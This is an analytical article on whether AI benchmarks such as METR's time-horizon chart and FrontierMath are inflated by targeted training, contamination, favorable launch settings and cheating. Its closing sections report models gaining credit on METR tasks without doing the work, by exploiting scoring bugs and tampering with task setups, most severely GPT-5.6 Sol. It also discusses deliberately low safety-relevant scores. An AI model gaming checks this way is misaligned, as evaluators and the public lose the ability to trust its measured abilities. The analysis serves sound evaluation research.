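One objection is that people would eventually notice the gap. After two years in the example, the chart would show the model succeeding on half of all 64-hour tasks, but it would succeed on only about a fifth of ordinary tasks of that length if its curve had a steepness of 1. Customers who gave it such work would notice, though perhaps slowly, since few people give a model a 64-hour job and record whether it succeeded.

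Forecasters also point out that other benchmarks show similar trends, which would be a strange coincidence if METR's trend were an artifact. Witkin, who wrote the critique *Against the METR graph*, replies in a discussion on the AI news site Transformer that those benchmarks share METR's weaknesses. Many rely on guesses about how long the tasks take people, and Witkin claims that the companies are "aggressively fine-tuning for all of them". If Witkin is right, the benchmarks could all be wrong in the same direction.

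The ECI and the time horizon could also be wrong in the same way without any targeting by developers. The forum post's author notes that people who build benchmarks choose questions that separate the current models. Around 2024, new benchmarks shifted toward mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, just as companies released models trained for that kind of reasoning. Benchmarks from 2024 onward separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as older ones. Similarly, the shortest tasks in METR's suite come from a different collection than the longer ones and probably separate models less sharply. Both measures began rising faster in 2024, and the author thinks these changes in the tests could explain at least part of that. The author calls the evidence "far from conclusive", and a real acceleration would also have made the two measures agree.

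### The trend line as a goal

A published trend can also change what companies and investors do. *Measuring is not enough anymore*, a LessWrong post, is by someone who made one of the tasks in METR's suite and is now "less proud" of such work. They believe METR's chart is "both predicting and causing the steady increase of AI capabilities", and compare it to Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles at a regular pace. Chipmakers came to treat that pace as a target and planned their investments around it.

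The post's main example for AI is *2026*, an essay by the venture capital firm Sequoia. *2026* says that if there is "one exponential curve to bet on", it is the performance of agents on long tasks. It extends METR's trend to predict agents that reliably complete a day of expert work by 2028, a year of it by 2034 and a century of it by 2037. (METR's usual horizon allows the agent to fail half the time, so "reliably" claims more than the chart shows.) According to the post, the essay probably brought more money into AI. Companies that raise money on the strength of a trend have a reason to keep it going. The post also says that some companies do aim at the chart, though its argument does not depend on this.

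This argument is about safety, and it does not necessarily mean that the chart is a worse forecasting tool. A prediction is more likely to come true if everyone works to fulfill it. Sarma and colleagues make this point about Moore's law. Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", and the American semiconductor industry used it as the baseline for its shared technology plans, which helped companies and governments coordinate their research.

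The comparison with Moore's law fails because the two trends measure different kinds of things. Moore's law was about the number of transistors on a chip, so a chipmaker had to add transistors to keep up with it. METR's tasks are a sample meant to represent a much larger range of work, so a company could keep up with METR's trend partly by improving on the sample more than on the rest of that work. The chart would then still predict METR's scores well but become a poorer guide to everything else.

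A commenter on the post objects that METR published its chart only on 19 March 2025, so it cannot have influenced the models it plotted, from GPT-2 in 2019 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Any effect on later models would be hard to isolate, because investors who committed money after seeing the chart might have put it into AI anyway.

### When a low score pays

A company may prefer a low score to a high one when the number feeds into a decision about safeguards, as Anthropic's AECI does. An accelerating trend might also attract regulators' attention. Sarma and colleagues expect companies to be reluctant to share measures of how much of their research AI has automated, partly because they fear regulation and damage to their reputations.

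A company could get a lower slope without falsifying anything. It could test the newest model at a lower effort setting, allow it fewer attempts, or rely on benchmarks where its models score near the maximum. It could also choose a convenient breakpoint. The choice of breakpoint could more than double Anthropic's ratio for Claude Mythos Preview.

Inflated scores can even make an acceleration look weaker. Suppose a company's first model scores 140 on a capability index, its second scores 154 a year later, and its third scores 168 half a year after that. Progress has sped up from 14 points a year to 28, a slope ratio of 2. If targeting had raised the second model's score by 2 points, to 156, but had not affected the third, the slopes would be 16 and 24, and the ratio would fall to 1.5. If instead the third model had scored 2 points too low because the company tested it half-heartedly, the ratio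 would be 1.7.

A forecaster therefore cannot correct for targeting by lowering every figure a company publishes. A launch score may be too high while a slope in the same company's safety assessment is too low, and the two errors may not cancel out. METR's time horizon is under pressure in both directions, because a long horizon may please investors but count as a warning in a safety assessment.

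The companies' publications so far do not fit this suspicion well. Anthropic published even the steepest ratio for Mythos Preview, and OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra High for self-improvement. Fast progress also impresses customers and investors, which gives companies a reason to report a steep slope. But Anthropic credited the acceleration to its human researchers, so it risked little by reporting the steep slope. Its openness is therefore weaker evidence of how a company would behave if the slope alone decided whether it could release a model.

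## The views that targeting is harmless or beside the point

Some people at METR and OpenAI think the measures have held up despite the companies' attention. The critic Nathan Witkin thinks METR's chart was so flawed from the start that targeting makes little difference.

### Would companies behave differently without the chart?

On LessWrong, a reader who uses METR's figures to think about the pace of AI called them about the worst benchmark for companies to compete on, because the tasks combine long independent work with the skills an AI would need to improve itself. A METR researcher, speaking personally, replied that companies already aim for self-improving AI, while the public doesn't know that it could be feasible within a few years. On this view, the chart's main effect is to inform outsiders, including policymakers, about something the companies were pursuing anyway.

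The researcher also said that if the chart's main effect were to draw investment into self-improving AI, companies would ask METR how to make their models more independent, business customers would choose suppliers by time horizon, and roadmaps with goals such as a 16-hour time horizon by the second quarter would appear or leak.

The absence of these signs is only partly reassuring. METR's staff would know if companies were asking them for advice, so the researcher's word is some evidence on that point. Contracts and roadmaps are mostly secret, so the fact that none has come out proves little. The nearest public example is Sequoia's essay, which put dates on ever longer agent tasks, but it is an investment firm's prediction, not a developer's plan.

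The researcher thinks it is much harder to plan around a time horizon than around Moore's law. This is plausible, because a chipmaker could work toward known dimensions for its next generation of chips, but an AI company can't know in advance what horizon a training run will produce.

Boaz Barak of OpenAI wrote that AI developers now have hundreds of millions of users, and that an ordinary user choosing between two models neither knows nor cares about benchmark results. He added that OpenAI does care about long tasks, especially AI research tasks, and has said so openly, but that the METR benchmark "has nothing to do with it".

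Outsiders can't check a company's motives. Barak's argument about ordinary users also leaves out investors, journalists and the businesses that buy AI for their programmers. OpenAI opened its launch post for GPT-6 Astra with a FrontierMath score, so it presumably expected some readers to care. Time horizons fit Barak's account better, since OpenAI has quoted METR's figures in system cards but not, as far as the launch posts show, in advertisements. OpenAI also sorts its own research tasks by how many hours a person would need for them, so it evidently finds METR's kind of measure useful for its own work.

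Barak and shash42, who wrote the LessWrong post on gaming the chart, disagree less than they seem to. shash42's complaint that METR's tasks overlap with the companies' training holds whatever the companies' motive. Barak's statement answers the charge that OpenAI is targeting the chart, but it doesn't show that the chart is still a reliable measure.

### When practice for the test is practice for the job

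A better defense is that some tests stay accurate even when people train for them. Someone who practices for a typing test becomes a faster typist, so the test is still useful to employers. If METR's tasks are samples of real work, a developer who trains a model on similar tasks is improving it at that work.

The strength of this defense depends on how much of the work the test covers. Suppose half of a programmer's job consists of clearly specified tasks with checkable results, the other half consists of vaguer tasks, and a test samples only the clear ones. Training raises a model's success rate from 40% to 70% on the clear tasks and from 20% to 30% on the vague ones. The test score rises by 30 points, while success across the whole job rises by 20, from 30% to 50%. The test overstates the gain by half, but the model has improved on both kinds of task.

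The same reasoning applies to FrontierMath. A model that has learned to solve unseen research problems has learned some mathematics, even if its developer trained it with the benchmark in mind. Practice in guessing answers without proving them is an exception, because it is less useful outside the test.

The ECI is protected differently, by combining many benchmarks. If each counts about equally, a result that makes a model look *d* points too strong on one benchmark raises its index by roughly *d*/*n*, where *n* is the number of benchmarks the model has results for. A result that is 10 points too strong would add 2.5 points for a model with only four results, Epoch's minimum, or about two months of progress at 14 points a year. For a model with twenty results, it would add half a point, or about two weeks.

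Averaging benchmarks removes errors peculiar to one of them, but not errors they share. METR warned of a shared error in November 2026, when it used Anthropic's internal index to estimate how much the company's progress had sped up. It estimated an acceleration of 1.9 times since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR cautioned that the index measures tasks that are easy to verify and may exaggerate the real improvement. It also thought that growth from 2023 to 2025 might have been unusually slow, which would make any later pace look fast. But it said the figure could turn out too low if AI automates more of the research.

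### What METR's precautions can and cannot stop

METR keeps many of its tasks private and requires that whoever runs the model on them retain none of the data. This makes the problems, or a model's attempts at them, less likely to end up in training data. When METR tests a company's model on the company's own servers, it presumably has to trust the company to comply. The requirement doesn't protect tasks whose solutions were already public, and it doesn't prevent anyone from ordering practice material on the same topics.

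METR's staff also choose the scaffold on a separate set of tasks, so a lucky result on the main set can't determine which one they pick. This protects the measure from METR's own choices, but it has no effect on how a developer trained the model.

METR also looks for cheating. It reported that the models it caught in 2025 were exploiting bugs in its scoring code or tampering with the task setup. Language models and keyword searches now flag suspicious runs, staff flag others by hand, and several people check the flagged runs before METR changes a score. Reviewers can recognize a run in which the agent got its points without doing the work, but they would have more trouble with a memorized solution, which may look like the work of an expert who goes straight to the answer. A model that has practiced on similar puzzles isn't cheating.

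The METR researcher on LessWrong listed steps METR takes to keep companies from competing over the chart. METR doesn't publish a leaderboard or color the models by company, and it discusses risks in several parts of the original paper. These steps probably have a small effect, because METR also publishes its raw data, which anyone can use to rank the companies. METR could go further by releasing figures less often, seeking less publicity or making a worse benchmark. The researcher found none of these options appealing for now, and each would leave forecasters with less useful information.

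### Witkin's case against the chart

Witkin argues that even an honest score on METR's tasks would mean almost nothing, because the tasks don't resemble real work and the human completion times are unreliable. He has little interest in who trained on what.

On the tasks, he relies largely on METR's own paper, which names five differences from real work:

- A computer can score every task, which leaves little room for judgment.
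- The agent never has to cooperate or compete with other agents.
- Few tasks require careful use of a limited resource.
- A single mistake rarely ruins the result.
- The surroundings change only when the agent changes them.

METR's team turned such differences into 16 "messiness factors" and scored every task longer than a minute on them. On the messiest half of these tasks, no model succeeded more than 30% of the time. Witkin thinks METR should have made this its main result.

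That 30% describes the models of early 2025, so it is weak evidence of how well current ones do. The messier tasks may also have been longer, which would explain part of the shortfall. Kwa and colleagues found that models improved at similar rates on the messier and cleaner tasks, so leaving out the clean ones might lower the line without changing its slope much. But they were comparing clean tasks with slightly less clean ones, since they reported that none of their tasks scored above 8 out of 16 for messiness, whereas writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

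#### The human testers

METR's human times for the HCAST tasks come from about 140 people, most of whom it found through its staff's professional contacts. That left about three successful attempts per task for the time-horizon paper. Witkin objects that METR can't draw conclusions about "humans" from so few people in one social network.

He also objects that METR paid testers by the hour, $50 to $100 plus bonuses, so slow work earned more. METR did offer a speed bonus, but only to the fastest person on each task, equal to that person's hourly rate times the average time everyone took. Suppose a tester earns $80 an hour on a task that takes three hours on average. Finishing an hour sooner costs $80 in wages, and the speed bonus is $240, so hurrying pays if it raises the chance of being fastest by more than 33 percentage points. That is a large increase, but a tester who could spend the saved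 hour on another paid task would lose nothing by hurrying. The pay scheme may have slowed some people down, though it is probably not the main problem.

The testers' unfamiliarity with the work matters more. METR's team watched recordings of 50 attempts and saw that, on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between a quarter and three quarters of their time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. On problems from METR's own code, the engineers who maintained that code were 5 to 18 times faster than the testers. Witkin argues that if an AI finishes a job that takes an outsider five hours and an insider one, the five-hour figure exaggerates how well the AI could replace the insider.

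METR agrees that its times are probably too long for an expert who knows the project. It suggests reading a two-hour task as one that a new hire or a freelancer could finish in two hours.

Some times may also be too short. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* points out that testers could drop tasks they were stuck on and mostly had to stop after eight hours. METR averaged only the successful attempts, so the hard tasks look quicker than they are. The contributor trusts the times that METR estimated without a successful tester even less. The time for the contributor's own task came mainly from the hours a test player reported, and both the contributor and the player earned more if that number was higher.

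#### Does the slope survive?

Defenders of the chart often reply that inaccurate human completion times don't matter much, because an error that overstates every task's length by the same factor leaves the doubling time unchanged. Witkin answers that the errors aren't uniform. Experts might save little time on a one-minute task but a lot on an eight-hour one. If so, the true task lengths cover a narrower range, and progress is slower than it looks.

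A short calculation shows how much this could matter. Let *R* be the ratio between the longest and shortest tasks, and let *c* be the factor by which the overstatement grows from one end to the other. If it grows evenly on a logarithmic scale, then:

true doubling time = measured doubling time × log(*R*) / log(*R*/*c*)

METR's longest tasks are roughly 10,000 times as long as its shortest. If the overstatement is twice as large for the longest tasks as for the shortest, a doubling time of 7 months becomes 7.6 months. If it is ten times as large, the doubling time becomes 9.3 months. Correcting for Witkin's objection would noticeably slow the long-run trend only if the error is very uneven, and even then the trend would remain.

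He has a stronger case about the recent part of the line, which depends on long tasks whose lengths METR mostly estimated. In METR's note on the limits of its method, one of the paper's main authors relays a colleague's warning that consistent errors in those estimates could have led METR to misjudge how much progress sped up in 2025.

Witkin also points out that METR's error bars reflect small changes in the set of tasks but not uncertainty about the human times. The METR author replies that adding random errors to the human times had minimal effect on the results. This addresses noise, but not a bias that affects all the testers, such as their unfamiliarity with the projects.

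#### The curve and the error bars

Another criticism also has nothing to do with targeting. shash42 suspected that METR's S-shaped curve almost guarantees a straight trend line, because each model's overall accuracy is enough to produce a rough version of that line. A METR employee, speaking for themselves, replied on LessWrong that many other curves give the same trend and posted a deliberately crude one as an example.

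shash42 also doubted that length predicts difficulty for tasks over a minute, so a commenter reran METR's data without the collection of very short tasks. Success still fell by about 7.6 percentage points each time the task length doubled, compared with 7.2 in the full set. But length explained only about half of the variation in success instead of 83%. Longer tasks are harder for AI on average, with many exceptions.

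The other criticism is that the test is too coarse. According to *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, the error bars of GPT-4, from March 2023, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, overlap substantially, although the newer model was obviously better. But models tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks, so, as the METR author notes, a comparison between two models is somewhat more certain than either model's estimate alone. The METR author still sees little point in caring whether a model is 10% or 20% above the previous best.

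### What METR concedes and what it defends

The METR author's note accepts many of the critics' points and raises others. Horizons are similar for mathematics and software, but 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks in which the AI has to operate a computer by looking at the screen. A model with a five-hour horizon in software might therefore manage only three to eight minutes on such tasks. Epoch AI's *where is my ten minute agi* makes the same point with a test of simple computer tasks that took people about 112 seconds. People scored around 73%, and the best AI systems of the time a little over 40%.

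Even in programming, a task's length sometimes doesn't predict its difficulty. When OpenAI tested models on SWE-Lancer, a set of paid freelance jobs, a job's price did not correlate with the models' success, although price should roughly follow the hours of work. The METR author doesn't know why. The note also warns against reading a 50% horizon as a list of jobs one can hand over to a model, because some work has to succeed at least 98% of the time before it's worth automating.

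The author stands by the long-run estimate that time horizons double every six to seven months, and by the resulting forecast of a horizon of one working month in 2030.

Witkin's conclusion goes further than his evidence. In the Transformer discussion, a commenter wrote that the chart must contain some signal and that the useful question is how much to change one's mind. Witkin replied that "the proper update is zero", because the noise is too great to say how much or how fast AI is improving. He allowed that the chart is decent evidence of some improvement in software engineering, which he thinks nobody doubted. His objections do support wide error bars and a lower estimate of what a given horizon is worth. But horizons have grown from seconds to hours, and none of the errors he identifies is nearly large enough to explain that growth.

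The commenter also asked Witkin for testable predictions, such as how long a group chosen and paid differently would take on the same tasks. Witkin said he would consider it. METR has added tasks that call for judgment, including one in which models design new AI evaluations for its researchers to score. Newsroom America reports that models remain weaker at judgment than at coding. The new tasks address part of the complaint about realism, but they don't correct the older points on the chart.

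### Where the views part

The three views give different answers to two questions.

| | Do developers target the measures? | Do the scores predict anything outside the test? |
|---|---|---|
| Targeting spoils the measures (shash42) | Yes, at least by training on the same kinds of tasks, perhaps without meaning to | Less than they seem to, because developers train hardest on what the test covers |
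| The measures survive (METR's researchers, Barak) | Companies want these abilities, but not because of the chart | METR's researchers say yes, for the rough pace of progress in software and research; Barak's comment doesn't address this |
| The measures were weak from the start (Witkin) | Yes, for the benchmarks that people use to support METR's; his main case doesn't depend on it | Almost nothing beyond the fact that AI is improving at software |

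The first question is partly about motives, which are hard to observe, and partly about training, which can leave traces in the scores.

Forecasters need to know whether the scores reflect ability at real work more than they need to know whether companies target the tests. If training for a test also improves a model at real work, forecasters can keep using the scores even if every company targets them. If Witkin is right, the scores would not be useful even if no company had ever targeted them. The most direct evidence comes from comparing the scores with work inside the companies. Ramez Naam does this in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* and concludes that AI handles much shorter tasks in practice than the forecasts imply.

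## Do developers train toward the measures? The evidence

A model trained on a test's problems should do much better on them than on other problems of equal difficulty. Epoch AI has published this comparison for three OpenAI models. METR's tasks are not divided this way, so the evidence on time horizons is less direct.

### The problems OpenAI could see

OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has most of it. According to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, the company has the text of all 290 private problems in Tiers 1 to 3 and the solutions to 237 of them. In Tier 4, before the corrections of June 2026, OpenAI had 28 of the 48 private problems with their solutions and had not seen the other 20. Those 20 are a stronger holdout than the 53 problems in Tiers 1 to 3 whose solutions OpenAI lacks, because a company that has a problem's text could still pay mathematicians to solve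 it.

OpenAI has agreed only verbally not to train on the material, as Epoch's Tamay Besiroglu disclosed in a comment on the LessWrong post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*. One reader urged Epoch to get the promise in writing. A mathematician who had contributed to the benchmark replied that a written promise would not be very reassuring, since compliance might be impossible to check and people often train on data without noticing.

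Other readers worried about a use that the promise doesn't clearly cover. A company that can run the test whenever it likes can try many small experimental models on it and keep the training methods that produce the best scores, without training any model on the problems. OpenAI has denied using FrontierMath data to guide the development of o1 or o3. It also had little time to do so for o3, which it announced about six weeks after Epoch introduced the benchmark.

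Epoch AI could not check o3's launch score against a holdout set. *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, published after the o3 announcement, reports that Epoch was still finishing a set of 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not receive. The published comparisons all concern later models. Epoch gave the split between holdout and other problems for GPT-5 Pro in October 2025 and for GPT-5.2 Pro in *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*. For GPT-5.4 Pro, it published percentages, from which the counts below are calculated.

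| Model | Problems | Solved, OpenAI has the solutions | Solved, held out |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro, two runs combined | Tier 4 | 3 of 28 (11%) | 5 of 20 (25%) |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | Tier 4 | 5 of 28 (18%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Tier 4 | 7 of 28 (25%) | 11 of 20 (55%) |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Tiers 1–3 | About 123 of 237 (52%) | About 22 of 53 (42%) |

The Tier 4 results rule out wholesale memorization. A model that had memorized the solutions would have solved nearly all of the 28 problems, but GPT-5.4 Pro solved seven. Epoch found "no evidence of over-fitting" in GPT-5.2 Pro's result.

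All three models did better on the held-out problems. If the two groups were equally hard, chance would produce a gap at least as large as GPT-5.2 Pro's only about 3% of the time. The held-out problems are probably easier for AI, which weakens the comparison. Suppose a model would solve 15% of the accessible problems and 55% of the held-out ones if its developer had no access to any of them. If access raised the first figure to 25%, the results would match GPT-5.4 Pro's, even though two fifths of the score on the accessible problems would be due to access. Epoch could test whether the held-out problems are easier by publishing the same split for Claude and Gemini, whose developers have none of the solutions. Its three posts give the split only for OpenAI's models.

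In Tiers 1 to 3 the gap goes the other way, with GPT-5.4 Pro scoring 10 points higher on the problems whose solutions OpenAI has. Epoch says the difference is not statistically significant. The standard error is about 7.6 points, so the true gap could be anywhere from 5 points in favor of the held-out problems to 25 points in favor of the others. If the whole 10 points came from access to the solutions, the model's overall score would have been about 42% without it instead of 50%. FrontierMath has too few problems for this kind of test to detect modest inflation. A larger holdout would help only a little, because splitting the 290 problems in half would still leave a standard error of about 6 points.

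Models from companies without access offer another check. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* lists GPT-5.5 at 51.7% on Tiers 1 to 3, Claude Opus 4.7 at 43.8% and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 36.9%. In September, Claude Fable 5.1 scored within ten points of GPT-6 Astra on Tier 4. Access may explain part of OpenAI's lead, but Anthropic's models reached most of OpenAI's scores without it.

The problems are less well protected than their solutions. When Epoch tests a model on its developer's servers, the questions pass through those servers, so the developer could in principle collect them. Commenters on the LessWrong post disagreed about how likely this is. Epoch ran one DeepSeek model on another company's servers for data security.

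A mistake in one of the ten public problems from the lower tiers provided a small test of memorization. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, the institute found in January 2026 that it had misstated the problem and that several models had correctly answered it as written. A model reciting the official answer would not have done that. One public problem is weak evidence, but the June 2026 corrections, which covered 123 problems in Tiers 1 to 3 and 12 in Tier 4, could provide a larger test. Where the old answer was wrong, a model trained on it would tend to repeat it, so Epoch could check whether OpenAI's models gave the old wrong answers more often than Claude or Gemini did.

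By September 2026 the Tier 4 scores were too high for a holdout comparison to be very informative. GPT-6 Astra's 97.6% corresponds to 40 of the 41 private problems left after Epoch removed seven in its corrections. At least 13 of the 20 held-out problems must have remained, and Astra must have solved at least 12 of those if its score covers the whole private set. Memorized solutions can't explain that unless OpenAI has gained wider access since March. OpenAI would have needed wider access or Epoch's help to get a score on problems it hadn't seen. According to *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位, Astra then solved the last problem no AI had solved, after which Epoch declared the tier saturated.

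### METR tasks with public solutions

METR's tasks are more exposed. About 34% of the tasks in HCAST, METR's main source, have public solutions (64 tasks), according to Witkin, who cites METR's figures. METR used 97 HCAST tasks in the original time-horizon suite, and about 33 of them would have public solutions if the proportion were the same.

Witkin concludes that about a third of the HCAST tasks in METR's suite have solutions in the models' training data. HCAST groups tasks with a shared structure into families, and he confirmed 35 of the 46 families in the suite. Eleven of the 35 consist of tasks with public solutions, and ten more consist of public tasks whose solutions aren't public. He checked families rather than individual tasks, and families differ in size, so the share of tasks could be higher or lower.

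Models also may not have memorized the public solutions. Developers collect much of the web for training, but a solution may have appeared only once among billions of pages, and a model may be unable to reproduce it. Witkin doesn't report whether models did better on the tasks with public solutions.

The largest possible effect is easy to estimate. Suppose a model has memorized the answers to a third of the tasks at every length and works honestly on the rest. Its success rate on tasks of length *t* is then:

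measured success = 1/3 + 2/3 × (real success at length *t*)

The measured success rate reaches 50% where the real rate is 25%. On a curve with a steepness of 1, that happens at three times the real horizon, so a model with a real horizon of two hours would appear to have a horizon of about six hours. Tripling the horizon is about 1.6 doublings, or about 11 months of progress at seven months per doubling. The actual effect is probably much smaller, since few models will have memorized everything.

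Memorization would distort forecasts less than individual time horizons if older models had memorized as much as newer ones. But newer models may have memorized more, because developers keep training on more data.

METR publishes its raw data, so an outsider could look for contamination by comparing models' success on tasks of the same length with and without public solutions. Much higher success on the tasks with public solutions would be strong evidence of contamination. It wouldn't show that a developer had deliberately trained models to do well on METR's chart, because public solutions can end up in training data without anyone choosing them.

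### Practice on similar tasks

Developers do train for the kinds of work that METR tests. OpenAI openly trains its Codex models for security contests and machine-learning work, as shash42 noted. Barak's denial was only about the reason for training on long tasks. OpenAI also trained the o3 version it showed in December 2024 on public problems from ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles.

These statements show that the training overlaps with the tests. To find out whether the overlap inflates a score, researchers have to give the model new problems in a different format. If the model has only learned the test's style, its results should drop sharply.

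The best check of this kind in mathematics is First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI on research problems. In October 2026 it gave five AI systems ten problems, ranging from geometry to statistics, that were known to have solutions of at most 12 pages. Each system had 24 hours and no human help. Thirty experts graded the solutions without knowing which system had written them. The systems had to write out full solutions, whereas a numerical search and a good guess can be enough on FrontierMath.

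GPT-6 Astra answered seven of the ten correctly for $36. ProofCouncil, a program built around Astra, answered nine correctly for $1,888. These results suggest that the Tier 4 score reflects real mathematical ability, but ten problems are too few to show how much. A score of seven is compatible with a true success rate from about 35% to 93%. The two tests also differ in difficulty, so Astra's 70% and its 97.6% on Tier 4 are not directly comparable.

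Kimi K3, an open-weight model (one whose files anyone can download) from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, did much worse. Every solution it submitted had major errors, and the reviewers judged it generally less capable than GPT-5.2 Pro, the leading model of December 2025. That would place Kimi K3 at least nine months behind closed models. In May 2026, Epoch had estimated that open-weight models were only about four months behind on general benchmarks.

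This pattern is a weak reason to suspect that open-weight models' scores are inflated. A model trained on benchmark-like tasks would score close to the leaders on familiar tests and far behind them on new ones. But First Proof tested only one open-weight system, on ten problems in one subject, and open-weight models may lag further behind in writing proofs than in other work. The lag may also have grown since May.

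Epoch has also built a test from unsolved problems, so nobody can prepare for it by learning the answers. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes 68 mathematical conjectures that were still open in August 2026. Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, chose them from 652 open problems for their interest and difficulty. An AI has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, on a budget of $300 per problem. Astra solved two of the 68 problems (3%), and the four other AIs solved none.

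The drop from 97.6% to 3% is not evidence that Astra's Tier 4 score was inflated, because the 68 problems in the new test had no known answer, while mathematicians had already solved every Tier 4 problem. The new test is more useful as a future measure that is better protected from contamination. The protection isn't complete, as Adamczewski and Bloom acknowledge, because part of a solution may already exist in the literature. On Tier 4, GPT-5.4 Pro apparently found a 2011 preprint, unknown to the problem's author, that let it skip much of the intended work. This was fair, since Epoch allows models to look up papers.

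OpenAI had the same concern about ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. GPT-6 Astra scored 100%, but it might have seen the older flaws in training, so OpenAI built another version from flaws of the previous three months. METR could similarly reserve a few new tasks for each release and compare the results with those on the old tasks, but it would need people to complete the new tasks too.

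### Favorable settings and the two scores for o3

OpenAI's o3 is still the clearest case of a launch claim differing from an independent test. OpenAI announced a FrontierMath score of 25.2% in December 2024. Epoch tested the model when OpenAI released it in April 2025 and got around 10%, according to Dataconomy's *OpenAI's o3 claimed 25 percent, independent test says try 10* (2025). A forecaster who relied on the December figure would have expected the public model to score about 2.5 times as high as it did.

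Several things had changed between the two tests:

- The model was different. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the ARC-AGI tests, had tried the December version and said the public o3 was "tuned for chat/product use", and that all released versions were smaller than the one it had tested, as BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower* reports.
- OpenAI allowed more computing. Mark Chen, its chief research officer, had said in December that o3 got over 25% with "aggressive test-time compute settings".
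- The problems were different. Epoch used a set of 290 problems, and thinks OpenAI may have used an earlier set of 180.
- OpenAI may have used a better scaffold.

Candid.Technology's *OpenAI's o3 model scores lower than initially promised* reports that OpenAI's Wenda Zhou confirmed the company had optimized the released model for cost, speed and general usefulness. The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured* reports that ARC Prize also found the public o3 much weaker than the December version on ARC Prize's own puzzles. The change of model therefore explains at least part of the gap.

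Nobody has measured how much each change contributed, but Epoch's experiments with GPT-5 show that settings alone can move a score by a similar amount. In Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025), GPT-5 scored 25% on Tiers 1 to 3 with the usual token budget and 29% with ten times as much. The extra budget probably explains only part of this, because GPT-5 had hit the limit on just 3% of the problems. Extra attempts had a much larger effect:

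| Runs of GPT-5 | Problems solved at least once |
|---|---|
| 1 | 29% |
| 2 | 35% |
| 4 | 39% |
| 8 | 43% |
| 16 | 45% |
| 32 | 46% |

Counting a problem as solved if any of eight runs of the same model solved it would add 14 points, almost as much as the 15-point gap for o3. A user would gain less, since they would have to recognize the right answer among eight attempts.

OpenAI did use repeated attempts for o3-mini, a smaller model. According to *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, it reported 20% with eight tries and 32% with a Python tool, while Epoch got 11% for the same model. The post concludes that people read too much into o3's 25%, which had initially alarmed its writer. Even Elliot Glazer, FrontierMath's main developer, had expected o3 to easily win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad because of that score.

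OpenAI's December figures included a lower score that matched Epoch's 10%, though people remembered the higher one. This is good evidence that OpenAI presented o3 in favorable settings, but it is not evidence that the company trained o3 toward FrontierMath.

Launch scores have since come closer to Epoch's. Epoch had access to GPT-5.4 Pro before its release and measured 50% on Tiers 1 to 3, and OpenAI listed the same model at 50.0% in its GPT-5.5 post. OpenAI may have copied Epoch's figure, which would be better for forecasters than publishing another one of its own.

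Still, the scores in a launch post can change. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026) compared snapshots of the GPT-6 Astra post. Claude Fable 5.1's score on one benchmark was 87.8% at 2:23 p.m. on 3 September, 78% by 5:17 p.m. and 83% the next day. GPT-5.6 Sol's went from 83% to 80.5% and back. The first figure for each model matches the one OpenAI gave for FrontierMath Tier 4, which has 41 problems, so Fable's scores would mean 36, then 32, then 34 solved. These changes are larger than some of the gaps between rival models. OpenAI said adjustments between a draft and the final version are normal. This doesn't explain changes made after publication, but OpenAI probably wasn't trying to lower Fable's score, since the score partly recovered.

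xAI's charts, like OpenAI's, have drawn complaints. In *Evaluating Grok 4's math capabilities*, Epoch AI criticized xAI for showing results with a Python tool on two competitions that people are meant to complete by hand, and for explaining little about how it had graded a third competition internally. Epoch still thought the overall conclusion about the model was sound.

Selective publication is harder to measure, because nobody outside a company knows how many tests it ran. Adamczewski and Bloom quote the mathematician Terence Tao's complaint that, in AI work on open problems, "successes are announced and failures are not".

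### When the model cheats

A model can also raise its score without its developer's help, by getting credit for a task it hasn't done. METR reported this kind of cheating in 2025 and rescored the runs. In June 2026 the problem became so large that METR could no longer give a single usable time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol. Its estimate was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored the cheating, and METR called none of the figures robust.

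The lowest estimate must come from counting every run with cheating as a failure, and the highest from counting those runs as successes. Leaving them out would give a figure in between. Counting them as failures may understate a model's ability, because it might have been able to do the tasks honestly. Leaving them out probably overstates its ability, because a model is likely to cheat more on tasks it finds hard.

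The difference is so large because a strong model already succeeds on most short tasks, so only the long ones can still move its horizon. If cheating on those counts as success, the fitted curve never falls to 50% within the suite, and METR's formula puts the horizon beyond the longest tasks. METR considers its measurements unreliable above 16 hours, and only the 11.3-hour estimate is below that limit.

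The lowest estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, 11.3 hours, would put it level with Claude Opus 4.6, which came out months earlier. The highest, 270 hours, would put it past the one-month horizon that Kwa and colleagues did not expect until years later. The two estimates are 4.6 doublings apart, or about 18 months of progress at four months per doubling.

This is some evidence about training, but not good evidence that OpenAI was targeting the chart, since a company gains little from points that METR may take away. Developers reward models for passing automatic checks on large numbers of tasks, and a model that has learned to pass checks will sometimes do so without doing the work. The cheating shows that this training can distort a score, though METR caught the distortion here because it reviews the runs.

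### How strong is the evidence compared with SWE-bench?

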